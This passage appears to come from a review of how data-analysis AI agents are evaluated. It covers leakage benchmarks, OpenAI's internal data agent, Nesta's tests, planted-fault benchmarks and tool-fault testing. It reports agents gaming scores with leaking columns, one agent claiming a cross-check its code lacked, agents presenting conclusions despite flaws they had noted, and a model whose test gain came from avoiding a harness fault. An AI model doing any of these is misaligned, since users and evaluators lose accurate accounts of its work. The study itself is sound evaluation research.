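Their main score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how precise a model's warnings remain as it flags more patients to catch more deaths. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that guesses scores about the share of patients who die. On the invented records, removing the leaking columns lowered a model's score from 0.45 to 0.27. On MIMIC-IV, removing them lowered the score by 0.38. On the Chinese data, the score of a model built by a small local agent fell from 0.28 to 0.14. The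 drops aren't comparable between datasets because the share of patients who die ranges from 0.5% to 8%.

The area under the ROC curve, a more common score, shows little of this and fell by only 0.07 on MIMIC-IV. It equals the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients die and two models each catch 100 of them, one with 100 false alarms and the other with 500. Precision is 50% for the first model and 17% for the second. But the ROC curve depends on false alarms as a share of the 9,800 survivors, which is only 1% for the first model and 5% for the second, so the second would look almost as good.

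Bao and colleagues then asked agents to build a model with the highest possible ROC score on the invented records. In one condition they didn't say when the prediction had to be made. In the other they told the agent to predict at admission and use nothing recorded later. The table shows how many runs used a leaking column:

| Model | Prediction time not stated | Told to predict at admission |
|---|---|---|
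| GPT-6 Astra | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4o | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The Claude runs show that an agent can avoid the mistake without being told. Claude confirmed that the leaking columns raised the score, then excluded them because they wouldn't be available at admission. These runs used a different harness, so they aren't evidence that Claude is generally more careful. The evidence for the last two rows is weaker because the team didn't keep the transcripts.

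Bao and colleagues describe the problem in the first condition as a badly specified objective, and partly accept that GPT-6 Astra did nothing wrong, since it maximised the score it was asked to maximise. A simple program with no language model, which adds whichever column improves the score most, also chose every leaking column in all ten runs. But a hospital manager who asks for "the most accurate model" may not think to state the prediction time. A human analyst would be expected to ask about it, and a data-analysis agent that doesn't ask can deliver a model that scores very well but is useless.

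Leakage also occurs outside medicine. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes tests of two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research. The problems included using test data during training and choosing what to report after seeing the results.

### Checking the method with code

Once experts have said which columns are available when, a program can check for this kind of leakage. In LeakBench, each column j has a time t_j at which its value becomes known, and the task has a prediction time t_pred. The availability of the column is

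A_j = 1 if t_j ≤ t_pred, and 0 otherwise.

A column that the agent computes from others gets the lowest availability among its sources. A "risk score" based on age (A = 1) and length of stay (A = 0) therefore gets A = min(1, 0) = 0, and the check rejects it. The check also rejects any new column whose sources the agent hasn't declared.

Tracing the columns' sources works better than searching for forbidden names. A list of forbidden names caught the leak in all ten runs, but in none after Bao and colleagues gave the leaking columns harmless names, such as "severity_index" for the length of stay. The source-based check still caught the leak in all ten. It also made no errors on 90 test cases, although the same team wrote both the cases and the check.

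The check has several limitations. If an agent declares false sources, the check accepts them unless the harness also traces them through the code. It can miss leakage during data preparation, for example when an agent rescales a column using an average that includes the test patients. It also can't verify that the outcome is defined correctly. Finally, it depends on someone deciding when each column becomes known. Bao and colleagues made those decisions themselves, and a study comparing them with independent experts' judgement is still under way.

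LeakBench has five other automatic checks. One makes sure that no patient appears in both the training and the test data. The others test whether predicted risks match actual death rates, whether the agent reports results for each hospital, how it handles kinds of patients absent from the training data, and whether acting on the model would do more good than treating everyone or no one. The principles come from published guidelines, but the team chose the numerical limits itself.

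Similar checks could have caught some of the mistakes in the eye study. A script could count how many records a filter classifies differently when "<" becomes "<=", and ask the user to decide if there are more than a few. If it had covered the right filter, it would have reported 184 eyes. A limit on the number of rows might have caught the finely divided follow-up, but only if someone knew roughly how many rows to expect. No such script could have detected that the conclusion about starting vision made no medical sense.

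### Right for the wrong reason

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for invalid methods in a wider range of work. It turned 100 published papers into research tasks and ran each with eight combinations of model and harness, for a total of 800 runs. An LLM judge then checked each run for 45 failure modes. It labelled 43.8% of runs "right for the wrong reason", meaning that they reached the target through a hidden bug, a data leak or luck.

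In one case, the agent had to classify signals, and it generated its own test data. It drew each class of signal from the same mathematical formula with different settings and added noise. It then reported that fitting this formula to the signals raised accuracy by 28.8 percentage points, exactly the gain in the published paper. Because the agent had built the classes from the formula, the result is only weak evidence about real signals.

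Another run received full marks for a report that described a cross-check of 30 passages in one text and 14 in another, but the code contained no such cross-check. A grader who reads only the report can't detect this.

The 43.8% figure is rough because it depends on the judge, and Fei and colleagues don't report how accurate the judge was for each failure mode. It is also a share of all runs, including low-scoring ones, so the share of successes that were undeserved may differ. Most of the tasks were open-ended research, which gives an agent more room for invalid shortcuts than a question about last quarter's sales.

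### The cost of experts

None of these studies reports how many hours its experts spent. Wu and colleagues think the need to check the code line by line, which they call a "verification time-tax", cancels much of the time the agent saves. This is plausible, but they didn't time the audit or compare it with the time an expert would need to do the analysis alone.

Audits are small because experts are expensive. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), professional auditors compared the agents' working papers with reference versions and repeated only a limited subset of the procedures, but still identified four recurring errors. In one, an agent looked in the most obvious document, a schedule of shipping deadlines, and concluded that the details it needed weren't available, although the full shipping log contained them.

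Such small audits provide little evidence of how common mistakes are. If experts checked 18 analyses and found nothing wrong, the true rate of faulty analyses could still be as high as 15%.

Experts also disagree, sometimes because a question has several defensible methods. In the AutoResearch study, three experts labelled 50 runs and went through five rounds of revising the definitions before their agreement reached a kappa of 0.85. This is much higher than the agreement between the two judges of DAB's failures, but experts who had not practised with the definitions and discussed them would probably agree less.

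Fei and colleagues also measured how much of this work a second model can do. A judge that received only the transcript, in a single call, had a kappa of 0.53 with the experts and found 64% of the failures they had found. A judge that could open the code, logs and data files and run code itself had a kappa of 0.75 and found 81%. Access to the files probably explains much of the gain, but the better judge also had more detailed instructions and an automatic quality check, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access. The judge may also do worse on new runs, because the team used these 50 to refine the definitions.

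Judges without such support are less reliable. In LeakBench, a small open model judged 22 submissions and agreed with the team's answers on 74.5% of the items. It answered "unsure" on 68% of the questions about whether a model would do more good than harm. A stronger model would probably do better, but there is little reason to replace an existing executable check with a judge.

Asking the agent to review its own work requires even fewer resources, and agents often find their own mistakes but don't act on them. In 82.5% of the AutoResearch runs, the judge found that the agent had identified a serious flaw and delivered its conclusion without fixing it. One agent reported that a simple model for forecasting energy use beat a neural network by 22.4%. In its own review, the agent noted that the neural network was almost certainly broken, which made the comparison "uninterpretable", yet the abstract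 still opened with the 22.4% figure. A harness could hold back a report until the agent has fixed such a flaw or changed the claim, though Fei and colleagues didn't test this.

A second model could also choose what the expert reads. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can pick out decisions that a user should verify. In some cases, a program departs from its documentation but still passes all the existing tests. For example, it might grade answers by similarity of meaning where the documentation requires an exact match. Eight models generally found more of the important decisions when software first sorted the evidence into groups of related actions. All the cases came from software engineering, so it is unclear how well the approach would find a wrong cohort.

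Wu and colleagues turned the mistakes they found into a checklist. Reviewers using it compare the model's formula with the plan, check the boundaries of every filter, look at the number of rows, and ask whether the direction of each effect makes sense. The team hasn't tested whether the checklist helps reviewers find more mistakes or work faster. A program could check the number of rows and do part of the filter check, and an LLM judge with access to the code could probably do much of the work of comparing the formula with the plan. Judging whether an effect makes sense still takes someone who knows the field.

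## Use inside the organisation: OpenAI's data agent and Nesta's tests

Employees who use an agent every day see far more answers than the few dozen runs an expert audit covers, and they often know roughly what the right answer should be. They also ask questions they need answered rather than ones written for a test. OpenAI has described its in-house data agent in several public accounts, and the research foundation Nesta has turned its own past projects into tests of Claude.

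### What OpenAI's employees asked

When Xu and colleagues described the agent in January 2026, OpenAI's data platform served more than 3,500 internal users and held over 600 petabytes in 70,000 datasets. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* (2026) reports that it had grown to 1.5 exabytes in 90,000 datasets by May. Many of the tables are near-duplicates that differ, for example, in whether they include logged-out users. In *AI Agents to Make Sense of Data at OpenAI*, a talk about the same agent, Xu adds that some tables adjust for fraud and some leave out certain records.

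In DAB, where agents receive a description of a few databases, choosing the wrong data caused relatively few failures. Emma Tang, whose team built OpenAI's data agent, told VentureBeat that finding the right table is the agent's biggest problem. The agent tends to settle on a table too early, and the team got better results by telling it to compare more candidates before starting the analysis. Tang gives no count of failures, so it's unclear how much more common the problem is than in DAB.

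Employees also use terms without defining them. The agent has made mistakes that anyone at the company would notice. In one answer it put ChatGPT's users at 5 million when the correct figure was 800 million. In another it mistook "Sora", OpenAI's video generator, for a video game character.

A fault in the data is harder to notice. One user asked why the use of connectors, which link ChatGPT to other services, had dipped in December. The agent traced the dip to a logging fault that left the old record of connector use empty from 13 November 2025. The company undercounted usage until a newer record replaced the old one. Nobody could have written a test for this fault before it happened, and a benchmark question asking for December's usage would probably have had the low figure as its reference answer.

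The agent can search OpenAI's Slack messages and internal documents, where employees discuss such incidents. It also helped that the user had already spotted the dip. The example doesn't show whether the agent would have mentioned the fault to someone who only wanted the December total.

Xu's talk includes a case with the opposite outcome, in which the agent investigated a jump in ChatGPT's weekly users in late March. It found no sign that duplicate logging was the cause and, after checking release notes and a news article, attributed the jump to the launch of an image generator. Xu accepts this explanation, though the evidence she presents is mainly that the dates match.

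Employees also asked the agent kinds of questions the team hadn't planned for. The team had assumed that everyone would ask for a metric, but many employees wanted to know what a document said or which group to join for access to a table. The agent wasted time running pointless queries on these questions until the team changed it to handle them. A test set written at the start would have missed these questions too, because the same people would have written it.

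### How a correction becomes a memory

Some facts that the agent needs are hard to find in any table or document. In one case it had to select the users in a particular experiment, which required an exact string from the experiment's settings. The agent couldn't guess the string and tried approximate matches. A stored correction, which OpenAI calls a memory, solved this in four steps:

1. A user corrects the agent, or the agent discovers something useful during an analysis.
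2. The agent offers to save it, and the user confirms.
3. The system stores the memory for one user, one Slack channel or the whole company.
4. When someone asks a related question, a search retrieves the memory and adds it to the model's instructions.

Xu gives the example of daily active users. The agent at first counted user IDs, but the team wanted only people who had sent at least one message, by Pacific time and without external accounts. An invented example shows the effect of the first two conditions, if the old query used London time:

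| User | Activity on Monday, Pacific time | Counted before | Counted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Sends a message at noon | yes | yes |
| Ben | Opens ChatGPT at noon but sends nothing | yes | no |
| Cleo | Sends a message at 8 pm, already Tuesday in London | no | yes |

Both queries report two active users for Monday, so the total doesn't reveal that they count different people.

A wrong memory can spoil many later answers. If someone in finance saves a definition of "customer" for the whole company, the product team may get wrong counts without knowing why. An audience member asked Xu how the team keeps memories from making the agent worse. Xu replied that bad memories do occur, that the team inspects the agent's reasoning and removes them, and that the model often doesn't use a memory that doesn't fit the question. The team was still looking for ways to test this.

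Xu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of memory with a single question, about daily users of ChatGPT's image generator. The agent finished in 1 minute 22 seconds with memory, but was still working after more than 22 minutes without it. This example shows that memory made the agent faster on this question, but does not show whether it made the agent more accurate.

### Regression tests with hand-written queries

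OpenAI's regression tests are separate from the memories. Each test pairs a question with a "golden" SQL query that an employee wrote by hand. The agent writes its own query for the question, and the system runs both. An LLM judge then compares the two queries and their results, and gives a score and an explanation. The team runs the tests continuously during development.

Storing a query instead of a number keeps the reference answer current, since the number of weekly users is different every week. Comparing both the SQL and the results also catches more mistakes than comparing either alone. Suppose a test asks for all messages sent in January:

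- Golden query: `sent_at >= '2026-01-01' AND sent_at < '2026-02-01'`
- Agent's query: `sent_at BETWEEN '2026-01-01' AND '2026-01-31'`

Both queries are right if the column holds only dates, but if it holds exact times, the agent's query stops at the first moment of 31 January and leaves out almost all of that day's data. A judge that read only the SQL could easily miss this, but the results would differ. Conversely, an agent that fails to exclude test accounts still gets the right total in a week without any, and the mistake is visible only in the SQL.

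The judge has to allow for harmless differences, such as an extra column or a whole number written as a decimal. Other disagreements are harder to settle, as when one test failed because the agent took the question to be about a dashboard and so chose a cleaned-up table over the raw one. The team understood this only after reading the agent's reasoning.

These tests can miss errors in the underlying data because both queries read the same tables. After the November logging fault, both could have returned the same low count, and the agent would have passed. The tests also cover only writing a query, not a longer investigation such as the one into the December dip. According to Xu, the questions are mainly the most common ones and the ones most important to get right, so the results provide little evidence of how the agent handles unusual questions.

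Corrections from users are a good source of further tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures and adding the failures that users report. For OpenAI's experiment filter, one test could use the question of how many users were in the experiment, with the exact string in the golden query. A second test could use a question about another experiment with a similar name, for which the saved string would be wrong. This follows Anthropic's advice to include cases where a behaviour shouldn't occur as well as cases where it should. Running the first test on a newer model without the memory would show whether that model still needs it.

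### What OpenAI has published about accuracy

Xu and colleagues give no error rate. In her talk, Xu says the agent is "right most of the time" and that context gets it "maybe 80%, 90% of the way there", but these are informal remarks, not measurements. QCon AI's listing, *AI Agents to Make Sense of Data at OpenAI*, dates the talk to 17 December 2025, slightly before the written account.

Later accounts don't fill the gap. VentureBeat reports the team's estimate that the agent saves two to four hours per query. It also says thousands of employees use the agent every day, but Tang's figure of more than 4,000 people covers all the data tools her team provides. ByteByteGo says the agent, by then running on GPT-5.5, worked "reliably", but gives no figure for this. All these accounts come from Xu, Tang and their colleagues, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

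A pass rate on the regression tests wouldn't measure how often the agent gets employees' questions wrong either. Anthropic says such tests should pass nearly 100% of the time, because they check that an agent can still do what it could do before. An agent could pass all of them and still fail on a large share of the questions employees ask.

### What silence from users proves

A company that doesn't know its agent's error rate may be tempted to rely on the absence of complaints. Suppose employees use the agent 300 times and nobody reports a wrong answer. If a share r of answers led to a report, the chance of no reports in 300 uses would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰. For r = 1%, this is about 5%, so r is probably below 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of uses approximates this 95% upper limit on r.

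But r covers only the errors that users notice and report. If e is the true error rate and d is the share of errors they report, then r = e × d, and the upper limit on e is 1% divided by d:

| Share of errors that users report | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| All | 1% |
| One in two | 2% |
| One in five | 5% |
| One in twenty | 20% |

If users notice and report one error in five, 300 uses without a complaint are compatible with a true error rate of 5%, or about 15 wrong answers.

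The calculation rests on several assumptions. The one-in-five share is invented, and OpenAI's accounts contain no figure to replace it. If users notice one error in five but report only half of those, the limit rises to 10%. The formula also treats the 300 answers as independent, but Xu and colleagues found that employees often repeat the same analyses. If the 300 uses were 30 questions asked ten times each, and each question always got the same answer, the limit for reported errors would be close to 10% instead of 1%, before allowing for errors that users don't notice. The result also applies only to questions like those already asked.

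Users are also much more likely to notice implausible errors than plausible ones. They would probably question a figure of 5 million ChatGPT users, but few would have questioned the eye study's count of 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978. Complaints therefore help a company fix its most obvious errors but can leave plausible ones uncorrected.

The number of complaints can also fall when accuracy hasn't changed. OpenAI's first users were mostly data scientists, because they could best judge whether an answer was right, and the agent later spread to finance, sales and other teams. If 5% of answers are wrong and data scientists report half of the errors, the team hears of 25 errors per 1,000 answers. If the newer users report only one error in ten, the team hears of five per 1,000, and the agent would seem to make a fifth as many errors as before.

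Employees also learn which questions the agent handles well, and those who distrust it may stop asking. The logged questions then become easier, so even a correctly measured error rate would understate the risk of error for a new user with a harder question.

OpenAI tries to make errors easier to notice by showing the agent's assumptions and linking to the query results. This helps users who can read SQL, but only up to a point. Xu showed her audience a 160-line query and admitted she had no idea whether it was wrong. The team also planned to have the agent compare its results with existing dashboards. A company needs to spot-check randomly chosen answers, including those nobody complained about, to learn the error rate.

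### Nesta's tests on its own past work

An organisation can test an agent on work its own staff have already done, instead of relying on complaints. Nesta's *Three tips we learnt from benchmarking Claude as a quant analyst* reports tests of this kind. The foundation's analysts knew which parts were difficult because they had done the original work.

| Task | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Combine messy administrative spreadsheets into one dataset | all |
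| Build a classification model that beats the human one on held-out data | all |
| Combine spreadsheets whose reporting method changes partway, with a general instruction to deal with such changes | none |
| The same, with the year of the change | about 20% |
| The same, with an exact description of the change | all |
| Other open-ended matching, cleaning and aggregation | about 20% to 30% |

A change in reporting is easy to miss because it need not leave cells empty or make a program stop. Suppose councils report the number of children they help until 2021, and the number of visits from 2022. If they help 1,000 children every year and visit each one 1.5 times on average, the figure jumps from 1,000 to 1,500 although the councils' work hasn't changed. In Nesta's tests, every run with the general instruction returned a clean-looking dataset that was wrong.

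The agent could evidently adjust for the change, since every run did so when given the exact details, but it failed to discover the change on its own. Similarly, Claude tested the model's assumptions in the eye study only when told to. A user who doesn't know about the change can't tell the agent about it, and is also the least likely to notice the error.

Nesta doesn't state the number of runs. If there were ten per version, the difference between none and two successes could easily be chance, unlike the difference between none and ten. Nesta also didn't compare the agent with human analysts under the same conditions. An analyst who received only the spreadsheets might have missed the change as well, though Nesta argues that a good analyst would investigate. The agent's success with the classification model is also less certain because Nesta mentions no check for data leakage.

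Nesta also tested the agent's choice of method by asking it to estimate how features of a survey affected its outcome on average. The agent reported effects for individuals in every run when it worked in R, but effects for the population when it worked in Python. Nesta considers both defensible but attributes the choice to the most popular software library in each language, not to the research question.

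In another task, the agent repeated a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in an outcome for a group affected by a policy with the change for an unaffected group. The method usually assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy. The agent's modelling choices changed the main estimate by up to 100%, which Nesta doesn't regard as wrong in itself. But Nesta's analysts had concluded that core assumptions of the model didn't hold, and no run reached that conclusion. Some runs raised concerns, but most presented the evidence as reassuring or inconclusive. Comparing estimates with the original wouldn't have revealed this problem, because it occurred even in runs whose model and estimates nearly matched the original's.

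Nesta first ran the tests on Claude Opus 4.6 and later on Claude Fable 5, with "no visible shifts in results". It hasn't published the tasks, so outsiders can't check the figures. But Nesta doesn't sell agents, so it has less reason than a company describing its own agent to present the results favourably. It also reports these failures even though it has given Claude Code to its whole staff.

### Why ADE-bench moved from models to context

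Nesta expects better harnesses and instructions to improve its results more than new models will. ADE-bench's developers gave up ranking models for a similar reason. Their benchmark gives an agent a database and a dbt project, a collection of SQL files that turn raw tables into the ones analysts use. A script often breaks something first for the agent to repair. ADE-bench then checks the work, for example by comparing the resulting tables with an answer key.

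When the developers presented ADE-bench at a conference in 2025, data teams wanted to know which set-up to use rather than which model. According to dbt Labs, a leaderboard would also have been unfair to some products. A vendor whose agent depends on a customer's documents and definitions could object that a test on an invented company leaves out the agent's main advantage. The developers now hope that teams will replace the tasks with their own, run them on copies of their own databases and compare different kinds of context.

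ADE-bench also offers a way to include questions without an exact answer. One task presents an analysis of whether racing drivers have become faster and asks which of six criticisms are valid, such as that it ignores changes to the track. The agent answers with letters, so a program can grade it. The task tests whether an agent recognises a flaw when given a list of possible problems. Real users don't supply such a list, and the task doesn't test whether the agent would look for flaws without one.

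The case for testing context is plausible, but commercial interests are involved. One of ADE-bench's two supporters was Macro, a product that optimises the context agents receive. dbt Labs also gives no scores to show that context matters more than the model. Nesta's results are better evidence, since adding a full description of the reporting change turned complete failure into complete success, while switching to a newer model made no visible difference. dbt Labs concedes that outsiders have less reason to trust a company's internal benchmark, especially if the company sells its own agent.

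### How practitioners combine the evidence

Anthropic assigns internal use, user feedback and monitoring to different stages rather than ranking them in a strict order. Trying out an agent in-house works surprisingly well at the beginning, but once the agent has many users, the team needs automated tests as the first check before each release. After release, monitoring shows actual use, but without reference answers for grading the agent. Anthropic calls user feedback "sparse and self-selected" and warns that it consists mainly of severe problems, but values it for revealing failures nobody had anticipated.

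Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a report on a talk by Anthropic's Marius Buleandra, also notes that complaints cover only visible failures, and recommends automatic transcript review to find others. *Turning Fails into Features* (Wilinski and Balocco, 2025) describes how Zapier, which makes automation software, turns feedback into repeatable tests but leaves the final decision about a change to real users.

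Automated tests need checking as well. Buleandra once found that a newer model beat its predecessor by nine points on a data-analysis test. The transcripts showed that the newer model often used a LIMIT clause to restrict the number of rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a fault in the test harness. Much of the gain disappeared after Buleandra fixed the fault.

Anthropic compares the combined methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. The combination works better when the methods miss different errors. If users miss 80% of errors and automated tests miss 50%, together they miss 40% if their misses are independent, but 50% if users miss everything the tests miss. Users and tests probably miss many of the same faults in the data. After the November logging fault, a golden query would have returned the same low count as the agent, and most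 users had no other count to compare it with.

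## Changing the data, the question or the tools on purpose

An evaluator who plants a fault in clean data, as in DAB, still knows the right answer. A probe is a narrower test of this kind. The evaluator deliberately changes one thing in a task, which can be the data, the question or a tool's response, and checks whether the agent still handles the task correctly.

Probing usually starts from a task the agent already solves, or from a failure someone has seen. If the agent reliably solves the original task and reliably fails the altered one, the change almost certainly caused the failure.

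### One change at a time

Suppose a shop's orders have a mean value of 50, and 5% of the values go missing for reasons unrelated to their size. Databases store missing values in different ways. An agent that averages the column without looking at it will report one of these means:

| Missing values stored as | Calculation | Reported mean |
|---|---|---|
| Empty cells | most software skips them | about 50 |
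| 9999 | 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 9999 | 547.45 |
| −999 | 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × (−999) | −2.45 |
| 0 | 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 0 | 47.5 |

Someone will notice a negative mean order value, and anyone who knows the shop will question 547. Nobody will question 47.5.

The evaluator can then keep the code −999 and vary the share of missing values. The mean is −2.45 at 5%, 39.51 at 1% and 48.95 at 0.1%, so the result goes from absurd to wrong but plausible. An agent that notices absurd results but never inspects the column would pass at 5% and fail at 0.1%. The share at which an agent starts to fail is therefore a clue to how it detects the problem.

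Some agents pass for a bad reason. For example, an agent that discards every value of zero or less would handle both 0 and −999, but it would also discard genuine free orders, such as replacements for damaged goods. The evaluator therefore needs a control version in which the zeros are genuine and a column marks them as genuine.

Each version also needs several runs. An agent with an 80% success rate has a one-in-five chance of failing any single run, even if the change makes no difference. If it succeeds in only three of ten runs after the change, chance is a poor explanation, because an 80% agent would do that badly in fewer than one in a thousand sets of ten runs.

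Changing one factor at a time keeps the number of tests manageable. With five factors and four settings for each, it requires 16 versions, including the original, while testing every combination would require 1,024. But some failures appear only when two factors change together. An agent may correctly handle −999 as a code for missing values, and may also correctly convert dollars to cents. If it converts first, −999 becomes −99,900, and its filter for −999 misses those values.

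### Checks that need no reference answer

A company's own tables may already contain faults, and often nobody knows the right answer to a question about them. Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, avoids this problem. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as checking relations between several related runs instead of comparing one output with a known answer. The table applies it to three orders of 100, 200 and 300 from three customers:

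| Change to the data | Sum | Mean | Number of customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 200 | 3 |
| Shuffle the rows | 600 | 200 | 3 |
| Duplicate every row | 1,200 | 200 | 3 |
| Convert dollars to cents | 60,000 | 20,000 | 3 |

Shuffling the data must change nothing, duplicating it must double the sum and leave the mean unchanged, and converting the amounts to cents must multiply both by 100. The evaluator can check these relations without knowing that the sum is 600.

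These relations hold only under certain conditions. Shuffling the rows can change the right answer if the question is about the first order in the file. Duplicated rows need new order numbers, or a careful agent will rightly remove them. If the values are converted from dollars to cents, the column label has to change too, and the check has to accept an answer converted back to dollars.

An agent can satisfy all these relations and still be wrong. If it treats missing values as zeros, it reports a mean of 47.5 on the original, shuffled and duplicated data, and 4,750 in cents. The join that counts Ben's order twice also passes, since its total of 800 becomes 1,600 after duplication and 80,000 in cents. A relation aimed at that mistake would catch it. Giving Ada a second address should leave total sales unchanged, but the agent's total rises from 800 to 900. Knowing how agents tend to fail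 therefore helps in choosing relations.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) extends the idea to agents that take actions. It compares the state an agent leaves rather than the text it writes, so two requests for the same meeting should both end with that meeting booked. An evaluator could likewise compare the tables that a data-analysis agent builds.

### RADAR: faults planted in tables

At Google, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, built a benchmark from planted faults. Twelve data-science experts contributed clean public tables and questions about them, which gave 53 tasks on 27 tables. For each task, experts then wrote programs that introduce up to five kinds of fault. These are examples for a question about the average taxi fare per mile:

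| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing value | A ride has no distance |
| Bad value | A fare is −1 |
| Outlier | A short ride costs $10,000 |
| Inconsistent format | One fare is "$18.50" and the others are plain numbers |
| Inconsistent logic | A ride ends before it begins |

Each program produces a faulty table, which the agent receives, and a repaired one, which is used to compute the reference answer. Every fault makes a naive calculation go wrong, so an agent can't pass by ignoring it. No fault affects more than 10% of the rows. Some repairs recover a value from other columns, such as a body mass index from height and weight. Others drop the row because the true value can't be worked out from the rest of the table.

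The 260 programs, applied to tables of different sizes, produce 2,980 test cases. The main comparison uses 313 of them, 53 clean and 260 faulty, with ten columns and about 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) per table. The models could run Python, and their instructions told them to watch for all five kinds of fault. Four of the nine models scored as follows:

| Model | Clean | Missing | Bad value | Outlier | Format | Logic |
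|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100% | 51% | 55% | 83% | 79% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74% | 55% | 65% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 38% | 42% | 60% | 74% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 40% | 47% | 65% | 64% | 48% |

If tested only on clean tables, o4-mini would have had a perfect score. Surprisingly, bad values such as −1 or "TEST" caused more failures than outliers in all four models. A person who scrolls through a column will probably spot a fare of −1, but an agent that only runs calculations may never display it.

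Gu and colleagues observed that access to Python let models apply generic routines, such as dropping every row with a missing value, without working out what was wrong. Consistent with this, DeepSeek-R1 was right on 67% of the cases where the correct repair was to drop rows, but on only 31% of those where it had to derive or replace a value. For o4-mini, the figures were 68% and 45%. However, table size made little difference to accuracy with Python, whereas without it accuracy fell almost to zero on the largest tables.

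Part of the gap between clean and faulty tables may come from the scoring, since RADAR accepts only one repair for each fault and requires an exact match. An analyst might reasonably exclude a ride that the reference table keeps by recovering its distance. The team tried to choose faults with an objectively correct repair, but two analysts could still disagree about some of them. Each column covers only about 50 cases, so small differences between columns mean little. Another model, o3-mini, even scored slightly higher on badly formatted tables than on clean ones.

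### RADAR's tables in 2026

An agent has to find a fault and then decide what to do about it. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) separated the two steps. For 154 of RADAR's faulty cases, annotators recorded which cells were wrong and how to repair them. Three models (Qwen Plus, MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-5 Mini) then answered each question from the original table, a copy with the wrong cells marked, and a repaired copy.

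Marking the cells that contained errors made only a small and uncertain difference to accuracy. With Python available, accuracy was 39 to 59 points higher on the repaired tables than on the marked ones. Showing these models where the errors are is evidently not enough. However, the repaired tables also reflect the annotators' decisions, and a model that repaired a marked table in another reasonable way would be scored as wrong. The gap therefore probably overstates how often the models made indefensible choices.

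In the same study, Zhang and colleagues tested the shuffling relation by moving the faulty rows from the beginning of the table to the end without changing any values. They asked the models to list the rows with errors that mattered. When the models read the table directly, GPT-5 Mini found all such rows in 44% of cases with the faults at the beginning and in 61% with the faults at the end. The other two models improved by about 12 percentage points. When the models used Python, the effect was smaller but in the same direction.

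To make use of this sensitivity, the team showed a model five shuffled copies of the table, combined the errors it reported, and gave an agent detailed instructions for checking and repairing them. This raised accuracy on the 313 cases by 4 to 19 points for five models, and the increase was clearly distinguishable from chance for four of them. The method required five extra model calls per question. Most of the five models are small or mid-priced, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

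### Changes that should and shouldn't alter the answer

*TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes questions from two existing benchmarks, one of them InfiAgent-DABench, and alters the tables in 19 ways. Twelve of the changes, such as reordering columns or splitting a table in two, leave the right answer intact. The other seven make the question unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary column. Human experts checked all 2,340 altered tasks. The study tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

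For the changes that preserve the answer, the team counted only tasks that a model had solved before the change. Claude Sonnet 5 failed 9% of the altered tasks and GPT-5.5 failed 13%. Some of these failures are probably ordinary variation between runs, since a model with a 90% chance of solving each task would fail a tenth of them on a second attempt even if the table stayed the same. But this variation can't explain why the hardest group of changes caused nearly three times as many failures as the mildest group, which included shuffled rows.

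Adding rows explicitly marked as not being observations hurt every model more than any other change. In a sales table, for example, the agent might include a line labelled "test entry, not an order" in the total.

The models did far worse when the right response was to decline or ask for clarification. Shi and colleagues gave full credit for declining with the right reason, and half credit for mentioning the problem but answering anyway. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 24 points out of 100, and didn't mention the problem in about two thirds of the cases.

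Contradictions were the hardest to handle. When the tables gave conflicting values for the same fact, or used one heading for two different columns, the models averaged 0.5 points, compared with 16.5 when information was missing. Missing information often stops the code, for example when a script refers to a deleted column, whereas a contradiction doesn't, because the agent can use whichever value it reads first. Scores improved considerably when prompts warned about such problems, but remained low.

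### AgentCheck: faulty responses from tools

An agent also depends on tools that may time out or return old data. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, present a workbench for testing this. It works with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services. A test has up to four steps:

1. The agent performs the task normally, and AgentCheck records every tool response.
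2. The agent performs the task again. AgentCheck replays the recorded responses but changes one of them.
3. Fixed rules decide whether the agent handled the fault properly, and an LLM judge adds a diagnosis.
4. The developer can add a remedy and rerun the agent against the same fault.

If the fault leads the agent to make a call that isn't in the recording, the call goes to the real tool.

The suite has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults. The tasks come from finance, science, geography, programming and general knowledge, so only some of them resemble data analysis. Five set-ups took the test:

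| Model and harness | Tool failures (of 40) | Silent data faults (of 40) | Security attacks (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain tool calls | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReAct loop | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Every agent performed worst on silent data faults, which include an outdated value, contradictory results from two tools, a response to a different question, and an empty result.

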